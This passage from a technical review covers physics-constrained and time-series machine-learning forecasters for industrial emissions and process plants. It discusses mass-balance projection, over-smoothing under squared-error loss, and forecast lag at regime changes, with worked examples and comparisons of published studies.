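Lastrucci, Gromotka and colleagues (2025), in *Picard-KKT-hPINN*, solved this by holding some of the outputs fixed. Their network for a methanol reactor treats the predicted outlet temperature as correct, so the enthalpies become fixed numbers and the enthalpy balance becomes linear in the flows. The ordinary projection then adjusts the flows. Mass and enthalpy balanced to within 0.001 per cent, but any error in the predicted temperature causes errors in the flows.

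Other methods correct all the outputs in repeated steps. Suppose that a flow and a concentration, in scaled units, must multiply to 6, and the raw forecasts are 2 and 4, whose product is 8. The first step approximates the law near that point by a straight line and projects the forecasts onto it, which gives 1.6 and 3.8, whose product is 6.08. A second step, with a new line, gives about 1.582 and 3.792, whose product differs from 6 by about 0.0001.

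In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints*, Iftakher, Golder and colleagues (2025) use steps of this kind and also handle inequalities, which could keep a forecast of slip from going negative. They note that with a curved law, finding the closest balanced point may require a global search that takes a lot of computation, so their method accepts a point that satisfies the law even if a closer one exists. Repeated steps also add computing time to every forecast.

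Mohammadi and colleagues avoid the repetition. They divide the range of inputs into regions, approximate the law by a straight line or plane in each, and compute each region's projection in advance. For each forecast, the model looks up the region and applies its projection once. They tested this on a simulated reactor with 150 to 170 data points, training each model 50 times. Plain, penalised and projected networks had nearly identical prediction errors. The penalty reduced the imbalance modestly, while projection reduced it by orders of magnitude. With only two regions, the approximation was too coarse and performance dropped severely.

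The constraint had an advantage in that test that it would not have in a plant, because one of the two imposed laws included the reaction rate with the same constants that had generated the data. In a plant, an engineer would have to estimate those constants, and the projection would force every forecast to agree with the estimates.

Enforcing a nonlinear constraint can also increase the expected squared error when the future is uncertain. In the earlier example with two equally likely hours, the best forecasts of flow and concentration multiplied to 45 kg/h, but the best forecast of the pollutant load was 50 kg/h. Each of these forecasts is a mean, so forcing the three to agree moves at least one away from its mean and increases its expected squared error. Linear balances don't cause this problem because the means already satisfy them.

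### Balances on predictive distributions

Some forecasters output a range of possible values instead of a single number. Marsh and colleagues train a network to predict a mean for each output and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how uncertain the outputs are and how their errors move together. The network then conditions this distribution on the balance, which changes the mean $\mu$ to

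$$\mu - \Sigma A^{\mathsf T}(A\Sigma A^{\mathsf T} + \epsilon I)^{-1}(A\mu - b),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. This is the projection formula with each output weighted by its uncertainty, and with $\epsilon$ at zero it is also the rule that engineers use to reconcile meters.

Suppose the splitter's forecasts of 62 and 45 have independent errors with standard deviations of 1 and 3. Their variances are 1 and 9, so the second outlet takes nine-tenths of the correction, and the corrected forecasts are 61.3 and 38.7. The balance also reduces both standard deviations to 0.95, because the fairly precise forecast of the first outlet now constrains the second.

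### Whether balances make forecasts more accurate

The table compares prediction errors with and without constraints in two sets of tests on simulated reactors.

| Test | Error measure | No balance | Soft penalty | Hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh and colleagues, first reactor, 1 training run | Mean squared error, × 10⁻⁴ | 107 | 9.4 | 3.6 |
| First reactor, 60 training runs | Same | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
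| Second reactor, 1 training run | Same | 140 | 104 | 16 |
| Second reactor, 60 training runs | Same | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Lastrucci and colleagues, methanol reactor | Mean absolute percentage error | 0.81 | not tested | 0.58 with atom balances, 0.71 with enthalpy added |

The hard constraint cut the error by a factor of 30 in Marsh and colleagues' first reactor and 9 in the second with a single training run, but it had no advantage with sixty. Lastrucci and colleagues found a similar pattern. When they trained on 35 per cent of their data, the network with both atom and enthalpy balances explained about three-quarters of the variance, while the other two did worse than a constant guess. On the full data, the network with both balances was slightly less accurate than the one with atom balances alone. However, they trained each network from a single fixed starting point, so that difference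 may be due to chance.

Both groups generated their data from equations that obey the balances they imposed. Marsh and colleagues added random noise, but no leaks or miscalibrated meters. The results therefore show how much a correct balance helps when data are scarce, but probably overstate the gain in a real plant.

Mass-balance losses have also helped in forecasting froth flotation, which separates valuable minerals from crushed ore with air bubbles. *Developing deep learning surrogate models for digital twins in mineral processing* (2024) forecast the gold content of a plant's concentrate up to half an hour ahead, using three kinds of network and no physics. It used 236 days of data, combining plant records with simulated values. Later work on the same process added mass-balance losses to all three networks, and each became more accurate. The LSTM improved most and the convolutional network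 least. A loss based on absolute errors did better than one based on squared errors.

In *Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Grade Prediction in Froth Flotation*, Nasiri, Iqbal and Särkkä (2024) penalised networks for departing from three standard flotation models. These networks outperformed ones trained only on data. The data came from a digital twin, a physics-based simulation calibrated to the plant, so the results don't show how the penalties would perform on raw readings from meters that disagree.

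The clearest evidence of a trade-off comes from farming. In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Predicting Nitrous Oxide Flux*, Yu, Dhaliwal and Chakraborty (2026) predicted daily nitrous oxide emissions from soil at four US sites, using 8,271 measurements. Their penalty pulled each prediction towards an estimate from the equations of DayCent, an established soil model, rather than enforcing a mass balance. They scored the results by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

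On randomly held-out days from the same sites, mean $R^2$ fell from 0.411 without the penalty to 0.090 at the heaviest weight. When Yu and colleagues trained on three sites and tested on the fourth, where the soil was more acidic and had much more clay, the penalty raised mean $R^2$ from −71.7 to −12.6 at a weight of 0.7. They suggest that DayCent's fixed constants are too crude to improve on local data but still prevent wild predictions on unfamiliar soil.

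That is plausible, but it is weak support for using the penalised model at a new site. An $R^2$ of −12.6 means that the model's squared error was still 13.6 times that of always predicting the site's average. There was only one unseen site, and the best weight was identified by its score on that same site. A second simulation model supplied nearly all the inputs. The random split probably also inflated the unpenalised model's score, since many test days fell close to training days.

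The largest test on measured data is in river forecasting. *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2023) compared an ordinary LSTM with the mass-conserving version in 530 US river basins, using two datasets that differ in how much rain they record. The median on a standard efficiency score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.77 without conservation and 0.76 with it for one dataset, and 0.74 for both models with the other.

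Frame and colleagues conclude that strict conservation appears to harm overall skill slightly, but the effect depended on the rainfall data. With the dataset that probably overstates total rainfall, the ordinary network scored higher in 323 basins and the conserving network in 208. With the other dataset, the conserving network scored higher in 282 basins and the ordinary network in 249.

### Faulty meters, missing terms and late forecasts

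The usual objection to projection is that it spreads the error in one value across several correct ones. In the SCR example, only the forecast of outlet NOx was wrong, at 20 moles instead of 27. Projection raised it to 21.75 and made the other three forecasts wrong by 1.75 moles each.

Weighting the correction by uncertainty, as Marsh and colleagues do, works well when the network assigns high uncertainty to its unreliable outputs. It doesn't help with a meter's constant error, because the network reproduces that error with low estimated uncertainty, and the correction falls on whichever outputs vary more. The network's uncertainty estimates can also be poor. In the first reactor, with thirty training runs, the ranges that should have contained 95 per cent of the data contained 99.9 per cent.

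A wrong or incomplete balance does more damage, because it can make a correct forecast wrong. Suppose the splitter has an unnoticed leak of 5 tonnes an hour, and a network trained on accurate readings correctly predicts 57 and 38 for the outlets. Projection raises them to 59.5 and 40.5 so that they total 100. The residual after projection is zero for every forecast, so engineers can't use it to detect the leak. They can instead record the residual before projection, which would stay near −5 here.

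Another remedy is to include a term that lets the model add or remove some material. *Towards CONUS-Wide ML-Augmented Conceptually-Interpretable Modeling of Catchment-Scale Precipitation-Storage-Runoff Dynamics* (2025) relaxed conservation in this way to allow for unmeasured groundwater. This improved the models, mostly in the timing and shape of the predicted river flow. But in many snowy catchments the term mainly added water, apparently to make up for the lack of a snow process in the model. A flexible term can therefore improve the forecast while hiding errors in the balance.

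Strict conservation doesn't ensure a realistic process either. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling*, built a mass-conserving network for a snowy basin in Colorado and trained it only on river flow. It predicted flow competitively with other models, but internally it removed the winter snow from the basin too early instead of storing it until spring. Because the network had a channel for evaporation and other losses, it could conserve mass even though the water left at the wrong time.

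The same gap allows a forecast that satisfies the balance to be late or too smooth. In Frame and colleagues' basins, with the first rainfall dataset, the median error in the timing of flow peaks was 0.3 days both with and without conservation. The modelled flows also varied less than the observed flows, with a standard deviation of about 85 per cent of the observed value without conservation and 84 per cent with it.

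A balance can partly correct a late forecast when one of its terms is a current measurement. Suppose the splitter's measured inlet jumps from 100 to 120 tonnes while the raw forecast for the outlets is still 60 and 40. Projection raises them to 70 and 50, so the total is right immediately. The division between the outlets may still be wrong, because a valve could have sent all the extra flow through the first outlet. If the inlet value is also a late forecast, projection does not correct the total either, because values that are all one minute late still balance.

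## Over-smoothing: why minimising average error flattens transients

A forecaster whose outputs satisfy every mass balance can still smooth away real peaks, steps and oscillations. Training on squared error causes this even in an ideal model, because the forecast that minimises expected squared error is the average of the possible futures, and averaging flattens any event whose timing is uncertain.

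### Telling transients from noise

Smoothing is useful when it removes measurement noise rather than real plant behaviour. Suppose electrical noise makes an outlet analyser's reading jitter by 2 mg/m³ around a steady NOx level. A flat forecast misses no real change in the duct, and a controller that followed the jitter would wear out the ammonia valve for no benefit. But if the reading swings by 20 mg/m³ because coal is reaching the burners unevenly, a flat forecast misses real changes in emissions.

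Squared error measures the gap between the forecast and the readings, noise included, so it doesn't separate real swings from measurement artefacts. An engineer can often tell them apart because a real swing in combustion usually shows up on other instruments too, such as the oxygen meter. A jump that appears only when the analyser finishes cleaning its sampling line is probably an artefact.

A forecast can vary less than the real variable and still be less smooth. Wildi (2026), in *The Accuracy Smoothness Dilemma in Prediction*, gives the example of a series in which each value is a new random shock plus half of the previous shock. The best forecast of the next value is half of the latest shock. Its variance is only a fifth of the series' variance, but successive forecasts are unrelated, so they change sign every 2 steps on average, compared with about every 2.7 for the series. Wildi's method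 lets the user set how often the forecast changes sign and then finds the most accurate forecast that meets this constraint, though it is somewhat less accurate than the unconstrained one.

### Why the best forecast varies too little

The variance of any outcome $Y$ splits into a part that the history $X$ explains and a part that it doesn't:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid X)\big].$$

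The first term is the variance of the conditional mean, which is the forecast that minimises expected squared error. The second is the average variance of the outcomes that could follow the same history. Unless the history determines the future exactly, the second term is positive and the ideal forecast must vary less than the outcome. Suppose outlet NOx has a standard deviation of 10 mg/m³, so its variance is 100. If the history explains 64 of that 100 one minute ahead, the ideal forecast has a standard deviation of 8 mg/m³. If it explains only 9 an hour ahead, the forecast's standard deviation falls to 3 mg/m³.

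Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026), in *Expectations vs. Realities*, prove that whenever some variance is unexplained, no single-valued forecast can both minimise squared error and have the same distribution of values as the outcomes. In a simulated system with random disturbances, they measured the unexplained share of variance as 5 per cent at 20 steps ahead, 57 per cent at 100 and 87 per cent at 200. The forecast that minimises squared error therefore has a standard deviation that is 97, 66 and 36 per cent of the outcomes' standard deviation at those horizons.

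The correlation between forecast and outcome gives the same result in a more practical form. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, take an outcome with a standard deviation of 1 and a forecast with standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$ with the outcome. The expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2 + 1 - 2\sigma\rho,$$

which is lowest when $\sigma = \rho$. The ordinary river network in the previous section roughly fits this rule. Its median efficiency score implies a correlation of about 0.88 if its forecasts have the ideal amplitude, close to the 85 per cent of the observed standard deviation that its flows showed.

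The formula also shows that restoring the full amplitude, by setting $\sigma$ to 1 instead of $\rho$, multiplies the squared error by $2/(1+\rho)$. The error rises by 5 per cent at a correlation of 0.9 and by a third at 0.5. Green and colleagues found a similarly small trade-off on nine real datasets, where accepting up to 5 per cent more squared error typically brought the distribution of forecast values 17.3 per cent closer to that of the outcomes.

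By the same formula, a developer can also lower a forecast's expected squared error by damping it. A forecast with full amplitude and a correlation of 0.6 has an expected squared error of 0.8. Multiplying its departures from the mean by 0.6 lowers the error to 0.64, a fifth less, without adding any information. *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error* (2026) describes this effect in weather models, where blurring can improve a score while making the forecast less realistic.

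Some of the amplitude loss is avoidable. Subich and colleagues found that weather networks learn to shrink fine detail before they learn to predict it, and regain part of the amplitude as their predictions improve. An undertrained plant forecaster may therefore flatten an oscillation that a better-trained one would predict.

### A pulse and a step at an unknown time

Suppose a one-minute pulse of height 100 is certain to occur in the next ten minutes and is equally likely in each minute. In any given minute, the outcome is 100 with probability 0.1 and zero otherwise, so the conditional mean is 10. The forecast that minimises expected squared error is therefore a constant 10, although no possible future contains the value 10.

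Now suppose the variable will instead step from 0 to 100 and stay there, and the step is equally likely to come in each of the ten minutes. By minute 3 the chance that it has happened is 0.3, so the conditional mean is 30. The best forecast rises by 10 a minute, from 10 in minute 1 to 100 in minute 10, even though the variable itself will jump from 0 to 100 in a single step.

The table compares these forecasts with sharper ones, averaging the errors over the ten minutes and all the possible timings.

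| Event | Forecast | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse | Constant 10 | 900 | 18 |
| Pulse | No pulse | 1,000 | 10 |
| Pulse | Pulse of 100 in one chosen minute | 1,800 | 18 |
| Step | Slope from 10 to 100 | 1,650 | 33 |
| Step | Jump to 100 in minute 5 | 2,500 | 25 |

The forecast that minimises absolute error is the median, which keeps the step sharp but removes the pulse altogether, because zero is the more likely value in every minute. A developer who switches to absolute error to sharpen load changes may therefore lose short emission spikes.

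The constant forecast also passes a mass-balance check over the whole period. Its values add up to 100, exactly the amount in the pulse.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) explains that a forecast shifted in space or time incurs one error where the event occurred and another where the forecast put it. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. Forecasting a pulse in the wrong minute gives twice the squared error of forecasting no pulse, so a sharp pulse has a lower average squared error than a flat zero only if its timing is right more than half the time.

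For oscillations, the penalty depends on the period. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) derives it for weather waves, and the same formula applies in time. If a forecast reproduces an oscillation of amplitude $A$ and period $P$ but is off by a time $\tau$, its mean squared error is

$$A^2\left[1 - \cos\left(\frac{2\pi\tau}{P}\right)\right].$$

A forecast that omits the oscillation has a mean squared error of $A^2/2$, which is lower than the error of a forecast that includes it but mistimes it by more than a sixth of the period. That threshold is 30 seconds for a NOx oscillation with a three-minute period and ten minutes for one with a period of an hour. Forecasts that minimise squared error therefore lose fast fluctuations first and keep slow trends.

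### When the average is not a possible future

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) generalise examples like these in a theorem in *Dirichlet-Guided Group Forecasting for Alleviating Over-smoothing in Time Series Forecasting*. A set of trajectories is convex if every weighted average of two trajectories in the set is also in the set. According to the theorem, if the set of physically possible trajectories is not convex, then for some mixture of possible futures, the forecast that minimises expected squared error is physically impossible.

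To prove this, suppose the set is not convex. It then contains two trajectories $Y_a$ and $Y_b$ whose weighted average $\lambda Y_a + (1-\lambda)Y_b$ lies outside it for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. If the future after some history is $Y_a$ with probability $\lambda$ and $Y_b$ otherwise, both futures are in the set, but the conditional mean is that weighted average, which is outside it.

Averaging trajectories that satisfy a linear mass balance gives a trajectory that also satisfies it, because the values that satisfy the balance form a convex set. But averaging pulses or steps that occur at different times changes their shape. For example, the average of a pulse in minute 3 and a pulse in minute 7 is two half-height pulses.

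The theorem proves only that at least one mixture of futures causes the problem. It also doesn't cover some important cases where the average is physically possible but a poor forecast. For example, if NOx is about to either rise or fall, the average is a flat line. That may be physically possible, because a plant can run steadily, but it poorly describes what is about to happen.

Zhang and colleagues show that giving the network several outputs, or heads, so that each can represent a different future doesn't by itself prevent over-smoothing. The plant's records contain only one future for each history. If training compares every head with that future, the total loss is a sum of separate squared errors, each of which is lowest at the conditional mean. In the pulse example, all ten heads of a ten-head network would predict the constant 10.

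Dirichlet-guided group forecasting (DGF) is designed to make the heads differ. It adds between 4 and 32 components to Moirai, a pretrained forecaster, and each component predicts its own range of trajectories. The network also estimates how likely each component is. It represents its uncertainty about those probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one.

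During training, DGF draws several sets of probabilities and uses each to sample a group of trajectories. It scores every trajectory on its squared error and on how well its slopes, curvature and mix of frequencies match the recorded future. Training then raises the probability of trajectories that score above their group's average. A separate term pushes the components' mean trajectories apart, up to a limit. For a single forecast, DGF gives the mean of the most probable component instead of averaging across components.

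On six standard datasets of electricity use, transformer temperatures and weather, DGF had 3 to 14 per cent lower squared error than the larger version of Moirai with ordinary fine-tuning. Its sampled trajectories were also 18 per cent better on road traffic and 39 per cent better on electricity use, on a score that combines errors of shape and timing. None of the tests involved an industrial plant under control.

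DGF's lower squared error probably just reflects a better fit to the data, and isn't evidence of less smoothing. No forecast can beat the conditional mean on expected squared error, so the fine-tuned Moirai must have fallen short of it. The shape score is more relevant, but another of the paper's results suggests that the sampled futures are too alike. On one of the transformer datasets, at 96 steps ahead, a randomly sampled trajectory had a squared error of 0.278, only 5 per cent above the most probable component's 0.265. If samples vary as much as real futures do, a random sample has twice the squared error of the conditional mean, as in the example of the randomly timed pulse, where the errors are 1,800 and 900. Either a far more accurate forecast was possible, or DGF's samples vary much less than real futures.

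Zhang and colleagues note that DGF needs a well-trained model to start from and that the sampling takes extra computation and memory. But in their small timing test, training with DGF was slightly faster than ordinary fine-tuning.

### How far ahead a cement kiln is predictable

Fayaz, Montiel-Bohorquez and colleagues provide the best plant data on where forecasts flatten in *A Multi-Plant Machine Learning Framework for Emission Prediction, Forecasting, and Control* (2026). They had two years of one-minute readings from a North American cement plant, which they also used to design a kiln controller. Each forecaster used the last 25 minutes of one gas's readings to predict the next 60. They trained the forecasters on squared error with data up to August 2021, left a two-month gap, and tested them on November and December.

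Fayaz and colleagues compared two designs. A recursive forecaster predicts one minute ahead, then treats its own prediction as a reading and repeats. A multi-step forecaster predicts all 60 minutes at once. Green and colleagues found that recursive forecasts tend to keep more realistic variation but have higher error. In the kiln, the error was too high, because it compounded and made the recursive forecasts diverge from the real readings within a few minutes.

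The multi-step forecaster's error for NOx, averaged over 3,000 randomly chosen moments, rose with the forecast horizon up to about nine minutes and then levelled off near 7 per cent. The error for carbon monoxide reached about 7 per cent at six minutes, while the error for carbon dioxide, which changes more slowly, stayed below 2 per cent for about 15 minutes. Beyond these horizons, the forecasts either fell back towards the mean or diverged from the real readings.

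The plant's NOx readings cluster around 250 parts per million, so an error of 7 per cent is about 18 parts per million. In one test event, the forecaster predicted a swing of about 25 parts per million in the first 18 minutes but missed another of the same size at about 30 minutes. A forecast that stays near the mean can therefore miss most swings and still have a low percentage error.

The NOx forecasts followed the real readings for 18 minutes in some events and for only six in others. Fayaz and colleagues present the forecasters as an early warning of high emissions, but an average over random moments doesn't measure how many high-emission episodes they predict or how many false alarms they raise.

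The nine-minute limit applies to a forecaster that uses only past NOx, and may not be a limit of the kiln itself. In a separate test, Fayaz and colleagues estimated the current NOx from the kiln's other readings, such as fuel and air flows. Adding the previous 20 minutes of those readings cut the error from 5.7 to 2.0 per cent. A forecaster that received the same readings might predict swings earlier, because the readings would explain some of the variation that past NOx does not.

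### Losses that preserve sharp changes

Developers can also change the training loss. Subich and colleagues did this by rewriting the squared error as

$$(\sigma - 1)^2 + 2\sigma(1-\rho).$$

The first term penalises the wrong amplitude and the second penalises poor correlation. But the second term shrinks when $\sigma$ does, so training reduces the amplitude of anything the model can't predict. The modified loss replaces the $\sigma$ in that term with the larger of $\sigma^2$ and 1. For any correlation below 1, the loss is then lowest at $\sigma = 1$, where the forecast has the real amplitude.

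Applying this loss separately to each spatial scale of GraphCast, a learned global weather model, improved its forecasts of tropical cyclone strength and extreme surface winds. The smallest features that the model represented realistically shrank from 1,250 km to 160 km. The extra training took 26.2 GPU-days, whereas training a comparable model from scratch takes roughly a GPU-year. A version for plant data would apply the loss separately to fast and slow fluctuations in time. It would restore their size but wouldn't supply the missing information about when they occur.

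Another family of losses compares the frequency components of the forecast with those of the outcome. *The Procrustean Bed of Time Series* (2025) points out that these losses also need a measure other than squared error, because the total squared error is the same before and after the conversion to frequencies (Parseval's theorem). The paper uses weighted absolute errors of the frequency components and reports 5.2 per cent lower squared error on average across 11 datasets, with the same network.

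Forecasting in the frequency domain can also cause over-smoothing. *RouteTS* (2026) shows an example in which a purely frequency-based forecaster put too much of the signal into the main cycles and reduced sharp peaks to small ripples. Its model adds a second branch that works directly on the time series to recover local changes.

*Time-o1* (2025) converts the future window into uncorrelated components and trains mainly on those with the most variance. It lowered squared error by about 2 to 5 per cent on four datasets, and worked best when it kept 30 to 70 per cent of the components. In one plotted example, it captured large peaks that a model trained on squared error had missed. Selecting components by variance could do harm when events are rare and short. A pulse that is equally likely in every minute has no dominant component, so dropping some of the components would discard part of it.

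Shape losses are designed to avoid the double penalty. Dynamic time warping stretches and compresses the time axis to line up two series before comparing them, so a peak that comes a minute late adds little to the loss. But a forecast can then score well even if its peaks come at badly wrong times. *Shape and Time Distortion Loss for Training Deep Time Series Forecasting Models* (2019) therefore introduced DILATE, which adds a penalty for distorted timing. In all six of the paper's experiments, training with DILATE gave better shape scores than training with squared error.

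Training on DILATE instead of squared error can greatly increase the squared error. In results that Zhang and colleagues tabulate for one network, it lowered the combined shape-and-timing error by 19 per cent on traffic data and 29 per cent on electricity data, but raised the squared error by 119 and 58 per cent respectively. In *Time-o1*'s tests with two newer networks, DILATE changed the squared error much less, with results ranging from 2 per cent better to 6 per cent worse. *Time-o1* reports only average errors for these tests, so it is unclear whether DILATE restored the peaks.

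### Scenarios instead of one forecast

A forecaster can avoid averaging by giving many possible futures, or scenarios. In the pulse example, 100 good scenarios would each contain one full-height pulse, with about ten of the pulses falling in each minute. An operator could see that a pulse is certain within ten minutes and has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any particular minute, neither of which the constant forecast of 10 shows. Scenarios likewise let a dispatcher see the size of a possible wind ramp separately from the uncertainty about when it will come.

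The scenarios have to differ in useful ways. *Deep Time Series Forecasting with Shape and Temporal Criteria* (2021) trains a forecaster to produce scenarios that vary in both shape and timing. In Zhang and colleagues' table, the average scenario from an earlier version of this method, STRIPE, had a squared error of 10.1 on traffic data, compared with 7.8 for a single forecast trained on squared error. STRIPE's best scenario had an error of 6.5, but nobody can identify that scenario until the outcome is known.

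The user or controller must still choose an action based on the scenarios. Averaging them into one forecast first would smooth out the transients again. Evaluating each possible action against every scenario keeps the information but multiplies the computation, which matters for a controller that has to act every few seconds.

### When a smooth forecast is the better one

The main argument for smooth forecasts is that when an event's timing can't be predicted from the data, a sharp forecast usually makes two errors, predicting a peak where there is none and missing the real one.

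Suppose the pulse consists of 100 moles of NOx and a controller injects one mole of ammonia for each mole in the forecast. With the constant forecast of 10 moles per minute, the controller leaves 90 moles of NOx untreated in the pulse minute and injects 90 surplus moles of ammonia over the other nine. If the forecast instead puts the whole pulse in one randomly chosen minute, the controller treats all of it one time in ten. The other nine times, it leaves all 100 moles untreated and injects 100 surplus moles of ammonia in the wrong minute. On average, it again leaves 90 moles of NOx untreated and injects 90 surplus moles of ammonia.

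The smooth forecast has the advantage of spreading out the surplus. The catalyst may be able to store much of an extra 10 moles a minute, but 100 moles at once is far more likely to push ammonia slip over its limit. If small errors do little harm and large ones do a lot, the conditional mean is a sensible basis for the dose.

The mean forecast is a bad basis for an alarm, because a constant forecast of 10 never crosses a limit of 50 even though a breach is certain. A plant that uses one forecaster for both purposes needs the probability of exceeding the limit as well as the mean.

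Green and colleagues suggest keeping squared error as the main criterion for choosing between models and, when errors are nearly equal, preferring the model whose values are distributed most like the outcomes. This helps to reject needlessly flat forecasts, but the comparison of distributions ignores timing, so a forecaster that gave the right values in random order would match perfectly. Total variation, which adds up the sizes of a forecast's moves, also ignores when those moves happen.

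The argument for smoothness applies only when the timing cannot be predicted. In the pulse example, the forecast that minimises squared error for each minute is 100 times the probability that the pulse falls in that minute. If a change in the coal feed made the pulse 90 per cent likely to fall in minute 6, that forecast would peak at 90 there without a special loss function. Before changing the loss function, a developer should check whether the plant already records a signal that precedes the event and whether the forecaster receives it.

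## Lag at regime transitions

Learned forecasters tend to be late when a plant changes operating regime, for example when grid demand rises and a boiler goes from half load to full load. A signal that precedes the change can keep the forecast from being late.

### Transport delay, measurement delay and forecast lag

Suppose a boiler's coal feeder speeds up at time zero. The extra coal takes time to reach the burners, and the NOx in the duct ahead of the SCR unit starts to rise at 90 seconds, which is a transport delay of 90 seconds. The analyser's reading starts to rise at 150 seconds, which is a measurement delay of 60 seconds. A forecaster that estimates the current NOx in the duct responds at 160 seconds. Its forecast lag is 70 seconds, counted from when the NOx in the duct started to rise.

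Only the forecast lag is a fault in the forecaster. The transport delay is useful because it leaves 90 seconds between cause and effect. But a developer who mishandles the other two delays can create forecast lag. If the model is trained to predict the analyser's reading, a perfect forecast of that reading 60 seconds ahead gives only the NOx in the duct now. To give 60 seconds of real notice, the model has to predict the reading 120 seconds ahead.

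Liu and colleagues measured the analyser's delay directly, using the air that periodically blows the sampling line clean. Air contains 21 per cent oxygen, far more than flue gas, so the oxygen reading jumps when the air reaches the analyser. The jump came 60 seconds after the signal that started the cleaning. The researchers then compared the NOx readings with the same readings moved 60 seconds earlier. The delay alone, without any forecaster, made the two differ by up to 73 mg/m³ when NOx was changing quickly.

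Published figures sometimes mix these delays. Zhang and Wang attribute the delay of 45 to 185 seconds in their SCR unit to changes in gas speed. But at the 8 to 12 metres per second they describe, gas would cross their 15-metre reactor in under two seconds. Most of the delay must come from elsewhere, probably the sampling line, the analyser and the storage of ammonia on the catalyst. The balance check described earlier, which compares the first 45 seconds of a forecast with gas already past the inlet, would then cover only a second or two of gas.

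### Why forecasts repeat the recent past

Some plant variables behave much like a random walk, in which each value equals the previous one plus an unpredictable step that averages zero:

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

The value $h$ readings ahead is the latest value, $y_t$, plus $h$ unknown changes. Those changes average zero, so the conditional mean is $y_t$ at every horizon, and the best forecast repeats the last reading, which forecasters call persistence. On a plot, the forecast reproduces every peak and step exactly, but $h$ readings late.

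Persistence does badly during a ramp because its error is the slope times the horizon. If NOx is rising by 10 mg/m³ a minute, a persistence forecast four minutes ahead is 40 mg/m³ too low. The forecast also keeps rising for four minutes after the ramp ends. Extending the latest slope would remove the error in the middle of a steady ramp, but on a random walk it doubles the expected squared error one step ahead, because it adds the last random step to the forecast even though that step does not predict the next one.

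A plot in which the forecast follows every peak is weak evidence of skill, because a time-shifted copy of the record would follow every peak too. *Loop Current Extension as an Effective Delayed Dynamical System* (2026), which forecasts an ocean current in the Gulf of Mexico, measures its models' skill only by how much they reduce error relative to such a copy.

*Machine Learning Prediction of NOx Emissions from Sewage Sludge Incineration* tests models that predict NOx five minutes ahead from 56 inputs, of which the latest NOx reading is by far the most important. The best model explained 96.0 per cent of the variance in the test data, but a linear regression explained 95.2 per cent. Most of that accuracy may come from repeating the last reading, and checking this would require a score for persistence, which the paper does not give. The paper also notes that two of its models captured the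 episodes above the emission limit, but on a long plot a forecast that was five minutes late would appear to capture them too.

One remedy is to train the model to predict the change from the last reading, then add that change to the reading. *Evaluation of machine-learning and deep-learning SPEI drought forecasts against persistence across timescales* (2026) did this for a slowly changing drought index, because a model trained on the index itself can have a low error while learning little beyond persistence. If a model trained on changes has learned nothing more than persistence, its predicted changes are close to zero, which makes the problem obvious. The method can't help a model forecast changes that the inputs don't predict.

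### How long it takes to detect a new regime

When a regime change comes without warning, the first evidence of it is a shift in the readings, and noise makes a small shift hard to recognise.

Suppose the readings have independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and their mean moves from $\mu$ to $\mu + \delta$. For a reading $x$, the evidence for the new mean over the old one is the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities under the two:

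$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)} = \frac{\delta}{\sigma^2}\left(x - \mu - \frac{\delta}{2}\right).$$

After the shift, $x$ averages $\mu + \delta$, so each reading adds $\delta^2/2\sigma^2$ on average. Evidence from independent readings adds up. To reach odds of $K$ to 1, the total has to reach $\ln K$, which takes about

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2 \ln K}{\delta^2}$$

readings. For a shift of one standard deviation and odds of 100 to 1, this is $2 \times 4.6$, or about nine readings. At one reading every 10 seconds, detection takes about 90 seconds. A shift twice as large takes about 23 seconds, and one half as large takes six minutes.

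These are averages, and a run of unfavorable noise can make detection take much longer. Noise in real plants also tends to persist from one reading to the next, so each reading adds less evidence than the formula assumes.

Requiring less evidence speeds up detection but causes more false alarms. Suppose a monitor runs this test continuously and restarts it whenever the evidence favours the old regime. At odds of 100 to 1, it would raise a false alarm about every two hours. At 10,000 to 1, false alarms would fall to about one a week, but detection would take three minutes.

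Most forecasters have no separate detector, but the same arithmetic applies to them. The conditional mean averages the old and new levels, weighting each by the probability of its regime given the readings so far. It moves gradually from the old level to the new one as evidence accumulates, so the forecast is late and smooth. The rarer regime changes are in the training data, the more evidence it takes to move the forecast.

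### When the transport delay changes

A forecaster can also be late because it applies the wrong delay between a known cause and its effect. Suppose a change at the burners takes 120 seconds to reach the stack at half load but 60 seconds at full load, when the gas moves faster. A model that has learned the half-load delay will predict the change a minute late at full load, while one that has learned the full-load delay will predict it a minute early at half load. If a model is trained on both regimes but can't distinguish them, squared error favours a forecast in which part of the change comes after 60 seconds and the rest after 120.

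The history window also has to be long enough to contain the cause. Yan and colleagues estimated the delays at a large coal-fired unit by finding the time shift at which each variable carried the most information about NOx. Boiler load led inlet NOx by 410 seconds, and coal feed led it by 450 seconds. They estimated another 300 seconds from the inlet to the outlet, so load led outlet NOx by nearly 12 minutes. If a forecaster of outlet NOx had a four-minute window, like the one in Zhang and Wang's test, such a load change would leave the window before its effect reached the outlet.

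Correcting for estimated delays can, however, make a forecast worse. When Yan and colleagues shifted each input by its estimated delay, the test error rose from 7.4 to 8.3 mg/m³. Adding the previous NOx reading as an input had a much larger effect, reducing the error to 5.1 mg/m³ without the shifts and 4.8 mg/m³ with them.

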